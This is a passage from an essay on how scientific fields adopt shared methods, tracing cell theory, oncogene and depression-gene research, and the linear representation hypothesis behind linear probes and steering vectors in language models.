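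Much of this came from theory. Liu traces it to a belief, going back to Aristotle, that living tissue thickens out of a nourishing fluid. But Schleiden, who influenced Schwann, had also looked at misleading specimens. He studied the endosperm, the tissue that feeds a plant embryo, in which many nuclei share one mass of living material before it divides into cells. An observer therefore sees nuclei first and separate cells later, and a better lens would have shown Schleiden the same sequence more sharply.

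### The discovery of cell division

Biologists found the right answer by studying three kinds of living thing that had little to do with each other.

The earliest observations of cell division were of microscopic organisms. In 1766 Trembley sketched a diatom, a single-celled alga, splitting lengthwise in two. Nobody at the time knew that a diatom was a cell, so nobody could take the sketch as evidence of where cells come from. In 1830 Charles Morren was the first to describe such a division and recognize it as cell division.

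In 1832 Barthélemy Dumortier described how a partition in thread-like algae grew inwards across a cell until it divided the cell in two. He also pointed out that these algae have no spaces between their cells, so new cells could not be forming between existing ones. Hugo von Mohl confirmed the division of algal cells a few years later.

The study of animal eggs took longest. Prévost and Dumas described a frog's egg splitting into smaller and smaller parts in 1824, but did not know that the parts were cells. In 1841 and 1842, Carl Bergmann was the first to both understand the splitting and recognize the parts as cells.

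Many of his colleagues had seen much the same thing but rejected this conclusion, largely because they defined a cell by its wall. Theodor Bischoff drew excellent pictures of a dividing rabbit's egg but denied that the parts were cells, mainly because they had no walls. Albert Kölliker had also drawn dividing eggs accurately, yet he wrote in 1845 that "Nothing whatever is known of a division of animal cells". Two years later he accepted that the cells of an early embryo always multiply by division.

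Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow made it a general rule in the 1850s that new cells form by the division of existing ones. Virchow gets much of the credit, although Baker considers Remak's work far more important. As late as 1849, Virchow had compared a new cell to a crystal and called the cell "the indivisible living One". When he reprinted the passage in 1856, he changed "indivisible" to "divisible" and said he had originally meant the word philosophically, an explanation Baker doesn't believe.

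Biologists changed their minds after they found organisms in which they could watch one cell become two, and after they stopped insisting that a cell must have a wall. They also had a rival theory, that cells come from earlier cells, which connected observations of algae with observations of frogs' eggs. Better lenses probably helped, because observers who could see a nucleus in each part of an egg had more reason to call the parts cells. But lenses were not the main reason for the change, since Trembley, and Prévost and Dumas, had watched division before Lister's work. New methods of preparing specimens cannot explain it either, because the aniline dyes that Hacking credits with much of the later progress in microscopy were not yet in use, and a dyed cell is usually dead.

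In 1867 Montgomery was still arguing, in *On the Formation of So-Called Cells in Animal Bodies*, that "cells" form physically from a sticky material. He quoted a line from Schwann about crystallization on the title page.

### Instruments that agree

Hacking begins his account of how microscopists can tell a real structure from an artefact, something that the instrument or the preparation has produced, with his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope, which forms images with electrons instead of light, shows small dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Biologists call these dots *dense bodies*. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts of the electron microscope.

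Skaer put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then treated the same specimens with a fluorescent stain and photographed their glow with a light microscope. The letters let him find the same piece of the same platelet in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes he knew he had been wrong. Later researchers found that dense bodies store serotonin and other substances.

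Hacking argues that electron transmission and fluorescence are essentially unrelated physical processes, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. The strength of this argument depends heavily on how detailed the match is. If two microscopes both show "globules", the match is slight, but it is hard to see how two unrelated processes would put dozens of false dots in identical positions.

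The grid provides a second argument. Its makers draw it in ink at a large size, with the letters, then shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The same letters are visible on the finished grid through almost any kind of microscope. Because the makers know what they drew, the grid is also a check on the microscopes.

This type of evidence depends little on theory. Hacking gives the example of the field emission microscope, which scientists used to make pictures of large molecules. They first thought the pictures were something like shadows and later decided that they came from diffraction, but they trusted the pictures throughout. He also emphasizes intervention, arguing that a biologist who pushes a glass needle into one part of a cell and watches fluid come out of the needle has more reason to believe that part is real than someone who only looks.

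He doesn't claim that agreement is conclusive. People who see a dark patch in the same place on a hot road from several angles conclude that it is a puddle, but they may be wrong. Agreement also doesn't reveal what a structure is. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as "the first photograph of the gene". The biologist Gunther Stent thought the title made no sense, because people knew so little then about what a gene was.

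### When two instruments share an error

Using two microscopes that work by different physics protects only against errors that come from the physics. Both of Skaer's pictures were of the same slices, so any damage from the slicing could have appeared in both. Hacking rightly concludes only that the dense bodies are not an artefact of the electron microscope. Preparation was also a serious concern with the light microscope. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Resolving the Inside of Cells*, it was unclear before 1900 which structures seen inside cells were real, since some might have come from the way people had to prepare the cells.

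A small calculation shows how much a shared error matters. Suppose a structure has a 50% chance of being real, and every instrument will show it if it is. If it isn't real, each instrument has a separate 10% chance of producing the same false pattern. There may also be a chance, c, that the preparation puts the pattern into the specimen, in which case every instrument will show it. The chance that k instruments all show a pattern that isn't real in the living cell is then:

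c + (1 − c) × 0.1^k

Once they have all shown the structure, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + this number) that it is real.

| Instruments that agree | Structure is real, if c = 0 | Structure is real, if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 95.2% |

If there is a 5% chance that the instruments share an error, a third instrument adds less than one percentage point of confidence, and the next seven add almost nothing. Preparing the specimen differently would help more. For instance, a polarizing microscope can show the fibres in some unstained muscle, which rules out the stain as their cause. The same reasoning applies to two AI interpretability tools that work from the same activations.

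Sharing a design is even worse. If two people in 1823 had both seen globules through similar uncorrected lenses, their reports would have counted as roughly one observation, as would the results of two researchers who run the same faulty program.

Researchers also have to choose which instruments count. Hacking himself says that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. This may be because techniques respond to different properties of a specimen. But researchers who try ten techniques and report only the two that agree have much weaker evidence than they appear to have, unless they can explain why the other eight showed nothing.

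Hacking's test could have exposed the globules as artifacts quickly, because a microscope with a different lens or aperture would have shown discs of a different size or none at all. It would have helped much less with free-cell formation, where most of the objects were real and the mistake was about how they developed. In the 1820s the French chemist François-Vincent Raspail studied the granules in germinating cereals. He saw them under a microscope and found with an iodine test that they contained starch. The two methods were about as independent as two methods can be, and both gave correct results about the granules, but Raspail still believed that each one would swell and become a new cell.

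## Cancer genes and depression genes: two rushes to a shared method

Microscopists took 174 years to get from Hooke's slices of cork to Schwann's cell theory, but geneticists have moved much faster. In the early 1980s, many American cancer researchers took up a new theory of cancer together with the laboratory techniques for testing it. Some twenty years later, psychiatric researchers did much the same with depression. Both groups soon produced a large literature. The cancer researchers' main idea has since led to drugs, while the genes that the depression researchers studied most turned out to matter no more to depression than other genes do.

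### The cancer package

For *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed cancer researchers and watched them work. She wanted to know why people with such different training had agreed so quickly on how to study cancer. She defines a scientific *bandwagon* as many people, laboratories and organizations committing their resources to one approach. She thinks the one in cancer research grew so fast because a *standardized package* of theory and techniques let each group join without rebuilding its laboratory.

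The theory was that normal cells contain genes, called proto-oncogenes, that can turn into cancer-causing *oncogenes*. The techniques, known as recombinant DNA, let researchers move a piece of DNA from one organism into another, copy it in bacteria and read its sequence. They were difficult at first but routine by 1980. For example, separating pieces of DNA by weight had required "golden hands" and a centrifuge, until laboratories could buy equipment that pulls the pieces through a gel with an electric current. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes in 1982. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on sequencing, gave his method to a student who had never sequenced anything, and in seven months the student sequenced about 1,000 bases, the letters of DNA.

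Researchers could also order *probes*, pieces of DNA that stick to a particular gene and show where it is. One laboratory got so many requests for its oncogene probes that a technician spent all day making and posting them, until the laboratory handed its stocks to a national collection. Fujimura calls these probes "black boxes", because their makers had designed them around specific hypotheses about what causes cancer, so a laboratory that ordered a probe also received part of the theory. Her later book, *Crafting Science*, treats theories, technologies and practices as things that scientists make together.

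The package gave laboratories what Fujimura calls *doable problems*. A laboratory could answer these questions with the new techniques and equipment it had or could easily get, and the work would satisfy somebody important, such as a funder. One researcher described his work to her as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein that helps turn cells cancerous, clone its gene, then sequence the gene. He admitted that this might not solve the cancer problem, but there was always money for sequencing.

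Most groups had their own reasons to join. Tumour virologists, who studied viruses that cause cancer in animals, were under attack for contributing little to human medicine, and the theory gave them human genes to work on. Vincent DeVita, the director of the National Cancer Institute, could use the theory to defend the almost $1 billion the institute had spent on cancer viruses. He told Fujimura that members of Congress fell asleep when he talked about molecular genetics, so he pointed at one and said that they both had genes that cause cancer. Young scientists needed quick results to win their first grants. Fujimura says that by 1984 people were joining mainly because it was a bandwagon, much like the later adopters in Arthur's model.

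The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the category was new in 1983 and applicants had good reason to use a fashionable word. But funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research, a broader category, also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987, so the growth was not only relabelling.

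### What it displaced and what it yielded

Some of the money for oncogene research came from other lines of research. DeVita told *Nature* in 1983 that he expected no budget increases, so other work would have to go, and that the institute had already cut chemotherapy by about 30% in six years. Those six years began in 1977, when oncogene research was still small, so its growth can't explain the whole cut. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's oldest and largest cancer centre, moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, who replaced the old leadership. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumours became an important treatment in the 2010s. Nobody can tell, from a count of oncogene papers or anything else, whether they would have arrived sooner if immunology had kept its place.

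In the mid-1980s the results did not obviously justify the expense. *Science* reported in 1984 that evidence for oncogenes as a cause of human cancers was accumulating rapidly but was still circumstantial. Fujimura takes no side on whether the theory was true. She explains its spread by how well it suited people's laboratories, budgets and careers, which could equally explain the spread of a false theory. She also remarks that anyone who enters uncharted territory will probably find something interesting.

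The theory had more than popularity to support it, because two groups had reached it by different routes. The virologists had found that normal cells contain relatives of the genes that tumour viruses carry. Robert Weinberg and other molecular biologists worked on tumours that no virus had caused. They transferred DNA from tumour cells into other cells, looked for recipient cells that began to grow like a cancer, and tracked down the gene responsible. By 1983 Weinberg's group was claiming that both lines of work had arrived at the same class of genes. The two groups shared many techniques, so they were not fully independent. But the transfer experiment would probably have produced nothing if no single gene from a tumour could change another cell, and it didn't require anyone to guess the gene beforehand.

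Twenty years later, J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's founders, was still giving a genetic account of cancer in *What Causes Cancer* (2003), though he was hardly a neutral source. Two drugs are better evidence for the theory. Trastuzumab, which American regulators approved in 1998, attaches to a protein that some breast cancers overproduce because they have extra copies of one oncogene. Imatinib, which they approved in 2001, blocks the abnormal protein that drives a type of leukaemia. But the proponents' larger promise of one explanation for all cancers, with hints of a common cure, did not come true, and doctors still treat cancer as many different diseases.

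### The serotonin gene

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the differences between people in their risk of depression. In the 1990s nobody could afford to search thousands of people's whole genomes for those genes, but a laboratory could cheaply check one or two places where people's DNA differs. Researchers therefore chose *candidate genes*, which theories of depression suggested might be involved, and compared people with different versions of them.

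The favourite was a stretch of DNA called 5-HTTLPR, which affects how active the serotonin transporter gene is. It comes in a short and a long version, and each person inherits two copies. It was a sensible choice because many antidepressants act on the serotonin system, and the two versions differ enough in length for a laboratory to tell them apart easily. Early studies reported promising links between candidate genes and depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

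In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues suggested that the results were inconsistent because the short version might make people more sensitive to stress, and so matter only for those who have had bad experiences. They tested the idea on 847 members of a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand. They counted each person's stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as trouble with work, money, housing or relationships, and recorded whether the person had been depressed in the past year.

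The gene on its own made no significant difference. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of the 91 with at least one short copy had been depressed, compared with 17% of the 29 with two long copies, or about five people. The team was otherwise careful. It found the same pattern in symptoms reported by someone who knew each person well. It found no such pattern when it compared events after age 21 with depression at 18 or 21, though it might have if the events were only a sign of some other inherited risk. It also warned against drawing clinical conclusions until someone had replicated the result.

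Other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018. Rutter (2010), a psychiatrist who defended this line of work, says new technology made it possible by letting researchers study individual genes alongside measured environments. Some people proposed selling a test for the gene to the public, according to Medscape (2009).

### Why positive results kept coming

The studies were much too small. In the largest genetic study of depression then available, the strongest single variant raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, calculate that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. They cite a review of 103 studies of candidate genes and environments, in which the median sample was 345 people.

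At the usual threshold, a study with 345 people would get a statistically significant result about 6% of the time if the variant had that effect, and 5% of the time if it had none. A significant result should therefore multiply the odds that the variant has the effect by only about 1.2.

To reach significance, the study would also have to overestimate the effect badly, reporting an odds ratio of about 1.35 or more instead of 1.044. So any small study that found an effect found a fairly large one. Researchers had assumed large effects when they decided that small studies would be enough, and the published results seemed to prove them right.

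Researchers also had many ways to find the pattern. *Genetic sensitivity to the environment* (2010), a review by Caspi, Moffitt and others, lists 20 studies of specific stressors, such as childhood abuse or a stroke, and counts 18 of them as positive. By the review's classification, seven of these found that each short copy adds to the risk, six that one copy is enough to raise it, and five that it rises only with two. Five of the 18 found the effect only in women or only for sexual abuse. Small studies might disagree like this whether or not the effect is real.

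A researcher who tries all three of these patterns on men, on women and on both together runs nine tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance 37% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Journals probably made this worse. In the review that Border and colleagues cite, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones.

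Most replications also started from the same gene, so they could not test the choice of gene. When one failed, researchers could suspect that they had measured the wrong kind of stress or looked at the wrong variant in the right gene, and both ideas led to further studies. Such explanations form what Lakatos called a protective belt, the secondary assumptions that researchers revise to spare a central one. None of these studies showed how often a gene with no connection to depression would have produced equally good results.

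### The defence

The first big setback came when Risch, Herrell and colleagues (2009) pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants in *Interaction Between the Serotonin Transporter Gene (5-HTTLPR), Stressful Life Events, and Risk of Depression*. Stressful events were clearly associated with depression, with an odds ratio of 1.41, but the gene's odds ratio was 1.05, close to the 1 that means no difference. According to *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*, a summary from the US National Institute of Mental Health, the team also used the 2003 study's definitions and found no effect of the gene in combination with stress either.

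Caspi and Moffitt gave a serious reply in their review. Pooling gives the most weight to the largest studies, and these often had the worst measures of stress. A short postal questionnaire misses events that an interviewer with a calendar would uncover, and people who are depressed tend to remember more bad things. Caspi and Moffitt reported that almost all the failed replications relied on brief questionnaires, while studies that used interviews or official records supported the original result. They were right that a larger sample doesn't repair a bad measure. But they sorted the studies after the results were in, when it is easy to find a difference between successes and failures.

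They also pointed to evidence from outside these surveys. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in fear, reacted more strongly to threatening pictures in people with the short version. Monkeys with a similar variant coped worse when experimenters separated them from their mothers, and mice without a working transporter gene were more anxious.

This resembles Hacking's argument from instruments that agree, and it is a reason to use that argument carefully. Skaer's two microscopes showed the same dots in the same places, whereas the results here agreed only that something about serotonin affects something about stress. The review counted outcomes as varied as startle responses, sensitivity to financial loss and social blushing. Each of these results could be true without supporting the claim about depression. For example, removing a gene from a mouse may have effects that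 a common human variant of the gene does not.

Rutter's objection was about the statistical scale used to compare groups. Suppose stress raises the risk of depression from 10% to 20% in one group and from 15% to 30% in another. The risk doubles in both, so the groups are equally sensitive to stress on a multiplicative scale. But it rises by 10 points in the first group and 15 in the second, so the second is more sensitive on an additive scale. Rutter thought the additive scale matched the biology better, and that critics who insisted on a logarithmic (in effect, multiplicative) scale were misguided.

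### Eighteen candidates against the rest of the genome

By then geneticists could use *genome-wide association studies*, which test millions of common variants across the genome in very large samples, so they didn't have to guess the right gene in advance. In UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009), Risch says such studies give more reliable findings than candidate-gene work did, though their positive results also need careful checking.

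Border and colleagues used genome-wide data to test the old candidates directly. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. More than a third of the studies had looked at 5-HTTLPR. The list also included several dopamine receptor genes and the gene for BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells grow. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which left much less room for the kind of flexible analysis found in earlier studies.

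Sixteen of the genes had one variant that most researchers had studied. The team tested each variant against up to eight measures of depression, then looked for combined effects with five measures of adversity, including childhood trauma and poverty, on both of the scales in Rutter's dispute. The threshold for significance was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which is lenient for more than 600 tests. Chance alone should have produced about two significant results. The team found one, for a variant that changed the severity of current symptoms by less than 2% per copy. None of the combined effects was significant.

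The team also compared the 18 candidate genes, as a group, with all the other genes in the genome and found that the candidates had no stronger link to depression. One dopamine receptor gene, DRD2, stood out in data from an international consortium, but not in data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Most earlier candidate-gene studies lacked this kind of comparison, which has the same purpose as running an AI tool with random parts in place of its learned ones.

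Several of the team's checks addressed the defenders' objections. Genome-wide studies don't measure 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred each person's version from neighbouring DNA, a method that was right at least 91.9% of the time in tests. Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66 in the same data, so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a real cause. The team also simulated data in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed any effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting.

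The team also tested the newer method by looking in UK Biobank for the 16 strongest results from the consortium's genome-wide study. Only three replicated, but the team had expected between two and seven because the effects are so small.

Genome-wide studies make their own assumptions. They look mainly at common variants and treat everyone diagnosed with depression as having the same condition. But they did not share the assumption in dispute, which was the choice of gene.

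The old program faded slowly. Border and colleagues found it still popular in 2016, seven years after Risch's analysis. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) used the candidate-gene method on a different set of genes, found tiny effects, and cited these as support for moving to genome-wide studies. Researchers can evidently keep using the method without the old belief in large effects.

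Some studies also still use small samples. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* (2026) looked for combined effects of immune genes and maltreatment in 749 people, 99 of whom had depression. Depending on the type of maltreatment, between 8% and 20% of the significant genes passed a loose threshold in a second sample of 509 people, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

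### What an observer could have known

Counts of papers and grants would have made both oncogene research in 1985 and depression-gene research in 2008 look successful. In both fields, a cheap technique and a plausible theory gave laboratories problems they could finish, and positive results came quickly. A general suspicion of single-gene claims would not have distinguished the two either. Medical Xpress' *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (2019) notes that researchers have clearly linked individual genes to the risk of breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

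The better clue was whether researchers had ever tested their choice of gene in a way that could prove it wrong. The cancer researchers had such a test early, because they could see whether tumour DNA changed other cells, and the experiment itself identified the gene. They were also lucky in their subject, since a single gene can have a dramatic effect on a cell in a dish, and depression offers no comparably simple experiment.

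Still, depression researchers could have learned that something was wrong before genome-wide tools were available. In 2005, with some extra genotyping, a laboratory could have measured a few genes with no known connection to mood in the same few hundred people and analysed them as flexibly as it analysed the serotonin gene. If these arbitrary genes had produced nearly as many positive results, the laboratory would have had good reason to doubt its results for the serotonin gene.

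## Linear probes and the assumption that concepts are directions

The depression researchers picked their genes in advance, and for years hardly anyone checked whether arbitrary genes would have done as well. Interpretability researchers make a comparable choice when they look for a concept inside a neural network. Linear probes and steering vectors, two of the tools that need the least compute, can find or change a concept only along a direction in the space of activations.

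### How the two tools work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) registers that a sentence is true. They label many sentences true or false, run them through the model and record the activation x at one layer. A training procedure then looks for weights w and a number b that make the score

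w · x + b = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b

positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The weights are a direction. With the earlier activation (2, 0, 5), the direction (1, 0, 1) and b = −6, the score is 7 − 6 = 1, so the probe's answer is "true".

A classifier more flexible than a linear probe would often score higher, but it might learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model already represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) explains that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning kept a 2019 probe linear for this reason when they recovered the grammatical structure of sentences. This restricted their tool and wasn't a claim about the model. Also in 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training each probe on a control task with random labels as well, to see how much it could learn on its own.

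To train a probe, researchers must know what property they are looking for and be able to label examples of it. A probe can fail even when the model represents the property, because a weighted sum may not capture the form it takes. A probe can also succeed on a property that the model doesn't use.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of a question that offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. Researchers run it through the model twice, once with the impatient answer attached and once with the patient one, and subtract one activation from the other. They repeat this for N such questions and average the differences:

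s = (1/N) × sum of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation with the impatient answer and a⁻ the activation with the patient one. When the model later answers a new question, they replace its activation a with a + λs, where λ sets the strength of the push.

Steering a model along a direction assumes much more than probing for that direction does. Adding the same vector has to work for every question, scaling it up has to produce more of the same behaviour, and everything else has to stay roughly unchanged. A probe can work well even when none of this is true.

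### What the hypothesis claims

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors a network had learned showed patterns such as king − queen ≈ man − woman, which suggested a single direction for gender. But how well such patterns hold depends a good deal on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger set.

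The modern wording comes from Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Zoom In* had made much the same claim two years earlier. Other researchers have since separated several forms of this *linear representation hypothesis*:

- The *strong* form says that networks represent all their features as directions.
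- The *weak* form says that they represent some features this way.
- The *causal* form concerns pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It says that the differences between such pairs share a direction (or a small set of directions), that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

It is reasonable to expect networks to represent concepts as directions, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and so can pick out a linearly coded feature in one step. But a network has many layers, so it could also use features that take several steps to pick out.

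There is also a mathematical case for treating concepts as directions, but the main proofs cover only a model's last layer, just before it chooses the next word. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers, and that the non-linear codes found so far were most often in the last layer. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch between the proofs and the experiments.

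### Can the hypothesis fail?

A single feature encoded in a different way is enough to refute the strong form, and Braun calls it almost certainly false for the type of network behind current language models. The weak form claims only that some features are directions, so one good example is enough to establish it, and no number of failures counts against it.

Lee and colleagues find that most of the literature implicitly relies on the weak form, and they doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. They would require every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

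average loss of (Wx + b) against the correct answer ≤ ε

where ε is an error that the researchers have declared tolerable. Whether the model *uses* the feature is a separate claim. To support that, researchers must change the representation and see the output change in the corresponding way.

This repair makes each claim testable, but it replaces one general hypothesis with an enormous number of small ones, and a success with one is little evidence for the next. For example, someone who wants to use a probe for deception in a new model can't rely on an old result about film reviews.

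Testing the hypothesis statistically doesn't avoid the problem. In one study, the real pairing of attributes with vectors was significantly more linear than shuffled pairings. As Lee and colleagues say, rejecting one model of randomness doesn't establish that the vectors have a linear structure. The shuffled pairings do at least provide a baseline for the observed score.

### How many papers test it

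Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis". They found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Three older papers used it or a close variant for other things, such as the idea that people picture quantities along a number line.

Some of this growth must be relabelling, as with the grants for oncogene research. Braun says researchers had long described the same broad observation as "vector arithmetic" or "semantic directions". The search also counts papers that attack the hypothesis, and it doesn't adjust for the rapid growth of interpretability as a whole in these years.

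The survey's sorting of individual works is more informative. The counts below come from its lists, leaving out one work that appears twice in the same list.

| What the work does | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Offers supporting examples | 11 |
| Offers counterexamples | 6 |
| Studies when the hypothesis holds | 1 |
| Tests it statistically | 2 |
| **All tests** | **20** |
| **Assumes it to justify a method** | **38** |

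Two of the 38 works that assume the hypothesis also test it, and the other 36 don't. The search found 612 papers, and the full table, which includes theory and criticism, has 67 works. Lee and colleagues chose works that frame their contributions around the hypothesis, so the ratio of 38 works that assume it to 20 that test it may not hold for the field. They also left out older probing research that never used the term, including Hewitt and Manning's.

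A ratio like this isn't damning, since far more people use thermometers than test them. Researchers can also use the assumption and still question it. The 38 include a well-known study showing how often steering vectors fail, and two works that share authors with the survey.

The way researchers justify the assumption is better evidence that it is entrenched. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers cite results about other layers and unrelated features as support, which can make a method look well founded when nobody has tested it in the setting being studied. The observations in those papers are still valid, but if researchers never try a non-linear alternative, they can't know whether it would have worked better.

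### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello is played on a 64-square board with pieces that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a line of the opponent's pieces flips them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on only lists of moves. It learned to continue games with legal moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it represented the state of the board internally.

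They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives their error rate as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. Linear probes did badly, and Lee and colleagues put their accuracy for black and white at 62–75%. The model seemed to represent the board, but not as directions.

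In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes scored about 99% by the fourth layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), accuracy with the same labels rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

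Relabelling can make this much difference because colour depends on a combination of two facts. Suppose the activation contains a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The piece is black when m × t is +1:

| m | t | Colour | Score of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Black | w1 + w2 + b |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −w1 − w2 + b |
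| +1 | −1 | White | w1 − w2 + b |
| −1 | +1 | White | −w1 + w2 + b |

The two scores for black add up to 2b, and so do the two scores for white. The black scores therefore can't both be positive while the white scores are both negative. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even though m and t are both perfectly readable.

A sceptic may call this a rescue, since the linear prediction failed and researchers then changed the feature until it succeeded.

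But the new labels had support beyond a better score. They suit this model, which plays both sides in turn and can apply one set of rules to "mine" and "yours" whatever the colours are. Nanda and colleagues also ran the probe on a randomly initialized model for comparison. When they added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the activations, the moves that the model predicted as legal changed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the same team also found a linear code for which pieces a move flips. That was a new result, so by Lakatos's standard it counts in favour of the adjustment.

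The interventions alone are not decisive, because Li and colleagues had also controlled the model in some situations with their non-linear probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides more helpful evidence by comparing the probes with a baseline, which estimates how much of the board someone could predict without working out any flips. This baseline is about 80%. The linear probe for black and white scored about 74%, so where the pieces had been placed could explain its whole score. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored about 99%, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

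For Othello-GPT, then, the relabelling was a discovery, though it supports a claim about only one feature in one small model. Researchers could also check the new labels against the true state of the board. Researchers who look for deception have no such record, so if their linear probe fails, they will find it hard to tell whether they chose the wrong feature or the model doesn't represent deception as a direction.

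### Seven days on a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. This is the best-known counterexample to the strong form of the assumption that concepts are directions.

The problem shows up when the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. Each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees from the next. Projecting a day onto the axis through Monday gives the cosine of its angle, and projecting it onto the perpendicular axis gives the sine.

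| Day | Monday axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both land at 0.62 on the Monday axis, so they can't be distinguished on that axis alone. They differ on the second axis, and linear methods can recover every day from the two axes together. The circle therefore shows that not every concept has a single direction, even when it can be read linearly.

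A researcher using linear probes could even miss the circle. To detect Monday, they can use the first axis with a threshold of 0.8, which only Monday exceeds. Every other day can be detected the same way along its own direction. After seven successful probes, the researcher would have seven directions and no reason to suspect that the days form a circle.

The difference between a straight direction and a curve matters for steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the model's activation from one day to another by two routes, along the curve and in a straight line.

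Along the curve, the model's answer shifted steadily through the days in between. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The idealized circle suggests that this happens because the straight line passes close to the centre. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, while every real day is at 1.

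Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast with months, letters and ages. They conclude that researchers should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. This changes the research frame, but it brings its own assumptions. They had to know the set of answers before they could fit a curve, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for honesty. They also began with a linear step, compressing the activations to 64 directions before fitting anything. And both routes end at the same point, so the straight line may be enough for someone who only cares about the end point.

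### Rings and spirals

Concentric codes are a more serious challenge to linear readability. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found one in a recurrent network, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. The network encodes an item's position partly by the length of the activation vector, so different positions form layers like an onion's. In the simplest version, with one full ring of points inside another, no straight line can separate the two. Adding a second direction doesn't help, because the rings already span two dimensions.

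It is less clear how common such codes are in language models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports a direct test on seven language models and four sets of concepts. Probes did almost as well on activations rescaled to the same length as on the original ones. Probes given only the length did little better than chance, so the information was in the direction, at least for those concepts.

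Other models place numbers on a spiral when they add. The spiral combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating patterns such as the last digit. Llama 3 70B seems to use a spiral for the periodic table. A spiral is also weaker evidence against the assumption that concepts are directions than it may seem, because several directions together can describe one.

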